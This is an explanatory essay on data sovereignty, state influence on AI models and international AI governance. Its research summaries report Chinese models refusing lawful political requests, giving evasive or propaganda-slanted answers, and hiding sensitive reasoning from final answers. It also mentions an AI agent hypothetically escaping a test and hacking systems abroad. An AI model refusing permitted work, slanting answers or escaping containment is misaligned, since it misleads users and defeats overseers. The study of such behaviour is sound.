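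Developers can also use text that others have already screened. The Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body close to the CAC, publishes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) lists a translated document on version 4.0 and describes the corpus's aims as ideological purity and better performance in Chinese. Both aims are plausible, since starting with clean text saves a small developer a great deal of work.

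### Does state-approved text change a model?

Researchers had evidence of this before chatbots became popular. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared simple language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with tools trained on Chinese Wikipedia. One test headline reported that Taiwanese leader Tsai Ing-wen hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A human reader and the Wikipedia tool both classified it as positive, but the Baidu tool did not.

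In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in modern models. They searched 189 million Chinese documents in a public training collection for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

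They then further trained Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

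The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers without being told which was which, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Another test covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English.

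Waight and colleagues make a good case that Chinese media control affects American models, over which Chinese regulators have no power. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. The evidence doesn't prove how much state media changed any commercial model, because companies keep their training data secret and people writing in different languages may hold different opinions.

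### What Chinese models refuse

The differences are much larger when Chinese companies build the models. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions.

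One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao.

Most of these models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The versions of each request differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

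| Share of requests refused, in English | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. American models were also more cautious about China, which Chinese regulation alone can't explain.

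The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. This is consistent with earlier findings that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism, and with official concern about services that can mobilise people. But the models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

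A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues was inconclusive on whether Chinese models single out harmful political requests for refusal, over other harmful requests, more than American models do. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the more permissive American models. Results also vary between tests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that 10 of 19 models treated claims critical of China much like other political topics.

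### From refusing to reframing

A fluent, slanted answer can mislead users who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two foreign models that answer questions about pictures. Across 21,708 trials, they counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's version of events. One such answer might describe the 1989 photograph of a man blocking tanks as a military parade.

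Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while slanted answers became more common. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer. Chinese models gave slanted answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as foreign ones, depending on which AI model judged the answers.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports a similar change in Qwen's text models. A model released in April 2025 refused 25% of the questions, while two released in February 2026 refused none and received the highest possible score for following the Party line. This test used only 16 questions in Chinese, and an AI model scored the answers. Frank also found differences between Chinese companies' models. In a separate check, human reviewers judged 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4 to be accurate, but found that 94% of those from a Qwen model repeated official propaganda.

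A regulator that measures only refusals could therefore conclude that Qwen has become more open. Liu and colleagues also found that counting refusals misses evasive answers. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

### Whose morals do the models have?

Chinese models' answers to ordinary moral questions look surprisingly American. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models with two questionnaires that thousands of people had already answered. One covers values such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority, and the other covers whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The study measured how closely the pattern of each model's answers matched each person's.

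All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but this difference was only a tenth as large as the general American lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, moved its answers only a little closer to those of Chinese people.

The first questionnaire is a doubtful guide to national values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers still leaned further towards the Americans' than that average did. The values a model expresses can also differ between languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often cited Chinese policies when it reasoned about moral dilemmas in Chinese, even when the question didn't mention China.

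The "core socialist values" rule therefore seems to have changed models' answers on certain political subjects much more than their answers to moral questions in general. This is to be expected, because the official tests concentrate on forbidden content, and a Chinese company can pass them without teaching its model how a Chinese family would think about divorce.

### Training text, tuning or filters?

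A model's political answers can come from its training text, the developer's later tuning of its responses, or a filter on the company's service. If the training text were the main cause, a model's answers should be far more censored in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

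The evidence for tuning is more direct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 before and after tuning. The researchers trained the earlier version to imitate the later one's internal activity on harmless questions. The imitation also worked on other topics, but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. It did not fail on those questions for Llama 2, so Qwen's sensitivity probably came from tuning, whether or not Alibaba intended it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning often contains sensitive material that is missing or reworded in its final answer.

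Studies disagree about where DeepSeek's censorship occurs. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked DeepSeek's R1 model 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, both on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud. Only the answers from DeepSeek's service stood out from those of other companies' models, which suggests that the service does much of the censoring. But *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in the model itself. According to a summary of that work in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers.

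These findings can both be right. *R1dacted* used 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 censors them, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum used a general set. One of their two measures is based on the median question, so a model that censored 40 of the 100 questions could still appear normal. The other is based on an average and would be more likely to reveal the censorship. The most reasonable reading is that R1 has some censorship built in and DeepSeek's service adds more, which is also the view in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

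### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek's chatbot app sends what its users type to servers in China. When the app became popular worldwide in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order set no end date.

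South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to the Chinese company that had received them and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Yew and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of a state defending its power over what crosses its digital borders.

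Berlin's data protection commissioner went further in June 2025 and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. It said DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be protected in China to a standard equivalent to Europe's. This is harder to fix than the South Korean problem, because a company can rewrite its privacy policy but can't limit the Chinese state's powers. Australia, Taiwan and others banned the app from government devices.

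All these measures concern DeepSeek's service. The company also publishes R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. A hospital could run the model in its own data centre to predict which patients will be readmitted. It would send no records to China, so the transfer problem would not arise, and any filter on DeepSeek's service would not apply.

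The effects of training and tuning would remain. They would probably matter little to a hospital, but a school that used the same model to teach Chinese history would have a serious problem. Users may not know which model is behind a product. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists built on Qwen.

An organisation with the right skills can retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on Chinese politics. Retraining is easiest when the model openly refuses to answer. If it gives slanted answers instead, someone has to know the subject well enough to notice the slant.

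### Sharing information about attacks

Data borders may also slow the defence against AI-assisted hacking. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* responds to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding weaknesses in software. According to a Cloud Security Alliance report it cites, the average time between the discovery of a weakness and the first real attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and then to 20 hours. A company that needs a lawyer's approval before sending login records abroad could easily spend most of those 20 hours waiting for it.

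The urgency is real, but the article gives no example of a transfer rule that delayed a defence, and studies of localisation laws have not found an increase in attacks. Transfer restrictions in privacy law affect the sharing of evidence that someone is exploiting a weakness, such as internet addresses and account names. They don't usually stop anyone from reporting the weakness itself, since a description of faulty code contains no personal data.

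The Cross-Border Data Forum proposes either a safe harbour to protect companies that share data for cyber defence, or a cybersecurity exception in the transfer rules. An exception would be clearer for a company with only hours to act. It could cover data needed to detect or stop an attack, and forbid the recipient to use the data for anything else.

China would need a second exception. Its 2021 rules on software flaws require companies to report any in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid people to tell any foreign organisation except the product's maker about unpublished flaws. A Chinese researcher whose AI finds a flaw in an American browser can therefore warn the browser's maker but not a foreign security company that protects its users. Governments have a reason to keep such rules, because their spies can use unpublished flaws. The article's proposal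 would presumably exclude adversaries from any sharing arrangement, so its exceptions would mainly help allies.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments want AI models, computing power or data under their own control, a goal known as sovereign AI. One reason is that foreign models may contradict the national view. Yew and colleagues describe a GPT-4 answer that presented the ownership of Dokdo, islets controlled by South Korea, as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government denies that any dispute exists, and the answer encouraged efforts to build Korean models. The answer was right that Japan also claims the islets, and South Korea is a democracy, so democracies can also want a model to repeat the official position.

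Language is a better reason to build local models. Yew and colleagues cite claims that Singapore's SEA-LION models have outperformed leading commercial models in Indonesian languages. A farmer who gets a usable answer in her own language benefits whatever her government's politics. Political control may matter more in other countries. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites reports of efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran to develop models that follow their governments' political agendas.

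Full independence is very hard to achieve. Tran points out that a model hosted at home may still rely on foreign chips, software tools and updates. A ministry that changes cloud providers may have to rewrite its applications, move its data, repeat its tuning and retrain its staff. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme, after it emerged that part of Naver's entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

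Foreign companies also market their technology to governments as a way to gain sovereignty. The American chipmaker Nvidia showed investors a world map of its sovereign AI projects in 2024. Such a project can give a country useful computing power, but its government still depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

### Borders around the models

Governments restrict AI models as well as data. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. The United States at first mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

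The Trump administration later imposed its own export controls on models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

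A data localisation law does not protect against the withdrawal of an AI model. A German hospital could keep every record in Munich and still lose its AI system for almost three weeks if it relied on one of the withdrawn models. No government can switch off an open-weight model the hospital has already downloaded, although the hospital may stop receiving improved versions. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a hospital that wants to guard against American export controls may choose a model with Chinese political censorship.

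## Can countries with different rules and values govern AI together?

So far they can, but only to a limited extent. Countries with very different values have agreed on ethical principles for AI, a UN scientific panel and a set of digital trade rules, but none of these stops a government from doing what it badly wants to do. Governments have usually reached agreement on data by leaving exceptions wide enough for each to keep its own rules. The United States and China have more reason to cooperate on preventing AI accidents and misuse than on surveillance or speech, although each would want some way to check what the other was doing.

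### The same promise with different exceptions

Many trade agreements require governments to let companies send data across borders, but the exceptions determine how much a government can still forbid. CPTPP, a Pacific pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, requires governments to allow transfers that companies make in the course of business. USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars governments from prohibiting or restricting such transfers. RCEP, which covers China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and ten Southeast Asian countries, bars governments from preventing them. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) gives the clauses from CPTPP and RCEP, along with one from a US-Japan agreement that closely matches USMCA's.

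| | CPTPP | USMCA | RCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on transfers for public policy reasons | Allowed if they go no further than the aim requires | Allowed if necessary, but not if they disadvantage foreign firms merely because data crosses a border | Allowed if the government itself considers them necessary |
| Orders to use local servers for public policy reasons | Same test | No such exception | Allowed if the government itself considers them necessary |
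| Who settles disputes | An independent panel | An independent panel | The governments, through talks |

Suppose a country, citing privacy, requires online shops to store customers' data domestically and send no copies abroad. Under CPTPP, another member could challenge the law before a panel. The government would have to show that privacy requires a complete ban, which would be difficult if a standard contract protected customers nearly as well. Under USMCA, it would probably lose more easily, because the rule against requiring local servers has no public policy exception. Under RCEP, the government could justify the ban by declaring it necessary.

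The agreements differ less when a government cites security. All three let members take measures that they themselves consider necessary for their essential security, and RCEP adds that other members may not dispute such measures when they concern data. China, which applied to join CPTPP in 2021, could defend its security assessments on this ground. Other members might accept that defence for satellite images, but they would find it less convincing for the Shanghai travel company's marketing list, especially since China lets the company send a slightly shorter list abroad under a standard contract.

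Vietnam belongs to both CPTPP and RCEP. Other CPTPP members agreed not to challenge its cybersecurity law for five years, until 2024, and none seems to have brought a case since. Governments may hesitate to start a dispute that could later threaten their own rules. CPTPP and USMCA also do not cover data that governments hold or have companies process for them, which is the data democracies most often localise.

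The EU protects its privacy rules in a similar way. Its recent trade agreements usually ban localisation but let each side adopt whatever personal data safeguards it considers appropriate. The text of its agreement with Australia, published by Australia's foreign and trade ministry (DFAT), bars either side from requiring the use of local computing facilities. Leblond's *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations* uses Canada to show how stricter clauses can make it harder for a country to regulate data.

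### "Data free flow with trust"

In January 2019, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should move freely as long as people and companies can trust the recipient to protect it. At the G20 summit in Osaka that June, 23 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration on the digital economy. India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign. India argued that such talks belonged in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where every member has a say.

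The phrase was easy to accept because it did not specify what would create trust. The EU's highest court wants people to have enforceable rights against foreign intelligence agencies. China trusts large data exports after its own regulator has reviewed them. The US increasingly considers whether the destination country is an ally.

*Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust* (Tan, 2025) describes how the G7, seven rich democracies, tried to put the idea into practice. In 2023 the G7 created a partnership, based at the OECD, in which officials and experts work on practical obstacles to data flows. Tan concludes that building trust remains difficult, both politically and in carrying out policy, and recommends starting with regional agreements instead of seeking a single global system.

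The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum is a working example. Its system comes from a scheme Asia-Pacific economies launched in 2011, in which an approved body checks whether a company meets 50 privacy requirements. A certified company can show customers and regulators in other participating countries that it follows a common standard. By 2025 the forum had 13 participants, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and Mauritius. But the certificate covers only the company's conduct. Like a standard contract, it cannot bind a foreign intelligence agency, so it would not settle the European cases about American surveillance.

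Singapore, Chile and New Zealand took another approach in their 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which has separate modules on subjects such as data and AI. South Korea has joined, and Tan lists China among seven applicants. PECC, a Pacific economic policy network, similarly wants the e-commerce chapter of the CPTPP trade agreement to expand to cover AI governance (PECC, 2025).

### How the WTO agreement lost its data rules

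The WTO talks show how hard it is to make stronger promises to more countries. In December 2017, 71 members began discussing e-commerce rules that would bind only those who joined. In 2019, the Trump administration proposed that the rules guarantee data flows, forbid localisation and stop governments from demanding to see software source code.

The Biden administration dropped these proposals in October 2023. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023) reported that the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to give Congress room to regulate big technology companies. Her office, USTR, explained that many countries were still examining their approaches to data and source code. Business groups and some members of Congress were angry. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* points out that Congress had backed the old objectives by large majorities,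 including 385 to 41 in the House. The proposals would have helped American companies abroad, but they could also have limited what the American government did at home.

Negotiators then removed the data provisions altogether, according to Jose and Kaukab (2025), in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*. The text they completed in July 2024 leaves data flows and localisation for later talks. It requires each member to have a law protecting personal data but lets members choose what kind. Members may restrict transfers to protect privacy if their laws also provide a way to transfer data under certain conditions. China's system would probably qualify because it has three export routes.

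Of the 91 participants, 82 supported the text. The United States did not, partly because it wanted a security exception that nobody could challenge at the WTO. RCEP already has such an exception for data, so the American position on this point was close to an agreement that China had signed. Kanth, a journalist who covers the WTO, reports that the United States also objected to the privacy exception.

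The supporters also wanted to add the agreement to WTO law, but that requires every member's consent, and seven members objected in February 2025. Brazil thought the text offered too little help to developing countries, while Indonesia and Türkiye opposed its permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as streamed films. India feared that the agreement would undermine talks among all members.

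In March 2026, 66 members with about 70% of world trade decided to go ahead with the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce anyway. The agreement will bind those that accept it once 45 have done so, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements*. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) reports that supporters hope to reach that number by mid-2027. Kelsey, in *The backdoor strategy to adopt plurilateral agreements in the WTO*, objects that a few influential countries are using the WTO's authority to support a treaty that WTO members never jointly approved.

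At the same meeting, members failed to renew the WTO's wider promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. It lapsed on 30 March, for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Two days earlier, China, the EU and the United Kingdom had all welcomed the new agreement, which has no rules on data exports and so did not require them to change their own.

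### The American campaign of 2026

The second Trump administration has gone back to opposing other countries' data rules, mostly by pressing governments directly. On 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling diplomats to lobby against them. Reuters obtained the cable, and CP24 republished its report as *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). The cable called for "a more assertive international data policy" and cited the EU's GDPR as unnecessarily burdensome. It told diplomats to track proposed restrictions and promote the privacy rules forum as an alternative.

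In the cable, the United States argued that data sovereignty laws raise costs, weaken cybersecurity and help governments censor people. The claim about costs holds mainly for broad bans on data exports, the claim about cybersecurity lacks evidence from real attacks, and the claim about censorship fits Vietnam much better than the EU. The United States itself restricts sales of sensitive data to China, so its actual position is that data should move freely between countries it trusts.

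RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, also noted that Washington was demanding easier access to foreign markets for its technology companies while making tougher demands on the same companies at home. This tension became a diplomatic problem in June, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. US diplomats then received talking points to answer fears of an American "kill switch" for technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

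Another cable, on 23 November, defended the CLOUD Act. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, its main arguments were that American law has safeguards such as judicial review, that many other countries have similar powers, and that China's laws give companies no comparable protection. Diplomats had until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments. Rubio complained that France's security certification and a proposed EU law on cloud services and AI would shut out American providers, and that the resistance had spread to Malaysia.

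These arguments, like Microsoft's in France, do little to reassure a government that worries about intelligence agencies or about what a future American president might order. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026), a trade policy consultant, develops the comparison with China, where no independent court can stop the state from obtaining a company's data. He admits that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately uses Chinese companies' expansion abroad to collect foreign data. A French hospital might accept all of this and still prefer a provider that neither the American nor the Chinese government can command.

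### Data promises in tariff deals

The United States has had more success with smaller countries that want lower tariffs. In October 2025 Malaysia promised to ensure data transfers "across trusted borders" for business, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Cambodia made the same promise, according to USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. "Trusted" presumably lets governments exclude China, but neither summary defines the term.

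Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that Cambodia also agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests. This gives the United States some influence over Cambodia's future agreements with China, a much larger fellow member of RCEP. Cambodia agreed only to consult Washington, not to seek its permission, but it may find American objections hard to ignore because it depends on American customers.

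In July 2025 the White House announced that Indonesia would recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection, according to ANTARA, Indonesia's national news agency. Companies sending data there would then not need to arrange other safeguards under Indonesia's privacy law. The EU's highest court has struck down two similar decisions after examining American surveillance law, but a government that has promised recognition in a trade deal has a reason not to examine that law closely.

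These deals can remove obstacles faster than the WTO can, but they depend heavily on American pressure. If the tariffs change, a partner may have less reason to keep its promise. The deals also don't give people any new rights over their data.

### What the AI agreements commit anyone to

International documents on AI ask even less of governments. Most set out principles or create a place to talk.

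| Document | Who supported it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | 193 member states | Reports on progress; the ethical principles are voluntary |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | The UN General Assembly | A yearly scientific report and yearly talks, with no binding rules |
| China's global action plan, July 2025 | China | Nothing of other countries |
| China's ethics action plan, July 2026 | China's industry ministry and partners | Nothing of other countries |
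| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |

The UNESCO Recommendation states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted the text, although its police use face recognition on a huge scale. A government can deny that its own monitoring is "mass surveillance", and UNESCO has no power to overrule it. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

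The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals. Like the UN's climate panel, it summarises the evidence without prescribing policy. It covers only non-military AI. Its reports could help governments that cannot test advanced models themselves, and give rival governments some agreed facts to argue from. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The General Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

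China's 2025 plan covers much more than safety. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, it includes open-source communities, joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets, as well as regular risk assessments and a widely recognised safety framework. It also supports the "lawful, orderly, and free flow of data". The words "lawful" and "orderly" allow for China's export controls, much as "trust" does for Europe's privacy rules.

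Under the 2026 plan on AI ethics, countries should manage ethical risks throughout an AI system's life and match precautions to the level of risk, but do so "in light of their national conditions", Xinhua reports. Each government can therefore decide how to interpret the plan at home. The industry ministry promises to cooperate with developing countries, help them build the capacity to govern AI, and encourage the sharing of technology for explaining AI decisions and reducing bias.

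Critics of China may see these plans mainly as a bid for influence. Cory argues that Chinese rules can spread through the sale of Chinese technology even if Beijing never tries to export its ideology. That is possible, but an African government that needs computing power and trained staff has good reason to consider an offer of both. The American approach of July 2025 also aims to export a complete set of AI technology to allies, and it creates dependence too.

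The Paris Call is more specific about safety but has far fewer supporters. France and Canada signed it on 9 November 2026, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It asks for outside testing of models "where appropriate" but leaves open who decides when that is.

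The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a binding AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires those who ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

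### Agreeing for different reasons

The best-known argument for cooperating despite different rules and values is in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, including Zeng Yi, who worked on the Beijing AI Principles. They argue that misunderstanding undermines trust between China and the West more than people often suppose. They add that even where the disagreements are real, countries don't need common standards for every use of AI, and can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the values behind it.

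Countries with different values have agreed on common rules before. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in 1947, recalled that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea. The captains needed common signals and a safe distance, whatever their political beliefs.

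Countries have reached a few similar agreements on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese official might want this to keep the Party in command of the army, and an American official might want it to keep an elected president responsible, so they can agree without persuading each other. However, the statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check that both sides comply.

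The argument is weaker when a measure depends on words that each side defines differently. The UNESCO sentence on mass surveillance won wide support because nobody had to agree on what it covered, but governments disagreed again as soon as they applied it. A rule about the distance between ships leaves much less room for disagreement, because both captains can measure that distance.

Countries that agree to alert each other about "serious incidents" could also disagree about what counts as one. France might report a model that broke out of a test and hacked a company. China might also want to report a chatbot that helped people organise a protest, because its regulators regard such help as a danger to public order. An agreement could avoid the dispute by listing the harms it covers, such as unauthorised access to computers or help with making a pathogen.

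Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend translating important documents, exchanging researchers and studying questions that matter to several cultures. These steps cost little and would correct some errors, such as the belief that China has no debate about AI ethics. They would do little to resolve disagreements that both sides already understand. For example, European officials know how China uses AI against Uyghurs, and better translations would not make them accept it.

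### Shared values or shared interests?

It helps to separate issues that require countries to agree about right and wrong from those that only require them to want the same result.

| Issue | Possible agreement | Are shared values necessary? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes a test and damages systems abroad | Warn the countries affected | No | Secrecy and embarrassment |
| Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | Test models for this before release | No | Checking that others do the tests |
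| AI in nuclear command | Leave the decision to people | No | Secrecy about military systems |
| State hacking with AI | Put hospitals and power grids off limits | Mostly not | Governments want to keep the ability |
| Police surveillance | Limit face recognition | Yes | Disagreement about the state's powers |
| Political speech | Common rules for chatbots | Yes | Disagreement about what people may say |

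Accidents and criminal misuse are the most promising areas for cooperation, because an AI-assisted pathogen could kill people in both China and the United States, whoever made it. Even in these areas, an agreement should define the dangerous act rather than the people it is meant to stop. The United States and China both oppose terrorism, but China has used the word to justify the mass detention of Uyghurs. Countries can test whether a model explains how to make a virus more contagious without agreeing on who is a terrorist.

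To agree on a common rule for surveillance or speech, China or Europe would have to give up something important. China would have to let courts limit its police, or Europe would have to treat privacy mainly as protection from companies. But countries often don't need a common rule. The EU can ban a use of AI in its own market, and China can require chatbots in its market to follow its content rules.

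This solution works less well when products cross borders. A Chinese model may give its political answers to students in a German school, and an exported surveillance system may help another government watch its critics. Germany can keep the model out of its schools. It is much harder to protect people from a surveillance system their own government wants, and an agreement with China on accidents would not help them.

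Some issues that begin as safety matters lead to disagreements about values. A warning about a companion chatbot that encourages suicide looks like simple safety information, and China and the EU both want to protect children. But negotiating how much emotional influence a company may have over adults would raise disagreements about freedom and the family. Negotiators could start with protections for children and leave the rules for adults to national law.

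### Rivalry and verification

Sceptics think the main problem is rivalry and mistrust rather than differing values. In their view, the United States and China would struggle to cooperate even if they had identical ethics, because each wants to stay ahead and neither can be sure that the other will keep its word.

Suppose both governments could make their companies test whether new models would help people make biological weapons, and the tests delayed each release by three months. If each government most wants only its rival to wait, each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does, so an agreement would need penalties. But if each prefers that both test, because a pathogen would spread across borders, each mainly needs confidence that the other will test too. The two situations are hard to tell apart from outside, and officials may disagree about which one they are in.

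Evidence supports both views. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China down. Yet China makes companies test chatbots before public launch, and the EU has imposed safety duties on developers of powerful models. Governments sometimes accept delays without waiting for their rivals to do the same. They are probably less willing to do so for military systems or models that could help build better AI.

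The history of arms control shows why verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. This supports the sceptics' view that a promise alone is not enough. By contrast, the Soviet-American treaty of 1987 on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and both destroyed the missiles it covered. The two governments still disagreed about most other issues, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' view that shared values are often unnecessary.

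AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and measure its electricity use, but these figures would not show whether a company was training a medical model or one for cyberattacks. To learn more, inspectors would need access to code and records that companies and armies keep secret. Developers can also copy a finished model in hours and run it elsewhere, and better training methods may reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

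Data laws also make it harder for countries to share reports of AI incidents. A useful report might include account names, internet addresses and the conversation that led to the incident. Chinese and European rules both limit sending such records abroad, so an agreement to share reports would need either an exception for data transfers or a standard report format that leaves out personal details.

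Some cooperation needs very little trust. A country can check another's warning about a software flaw by testing its own systems, and it can try a shared safety test on its own models. False warnings would soon become obvious. To share such warnings, China would have to change its rule against telling most foreign organisations about unpublished software flaws, and American agencies would have to disclose some flaws they might otherwise use for spying.

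UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go much further. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The WTO's e-commerce talks are a discouraging precedent. Formal negotiations took more than five years, succeeded only after negotiators dropped the data rules, and produced an agreement that is still not in force. A crisis could make governments move faster, as it has in arms control. Without one, they might agree within a year on which incidents to report and whom to contact. Independent inspectors inside American and Chinese AI laboratories seem very unlikely by then, since the United States voted against even appointing a panel of scientists to write reports.
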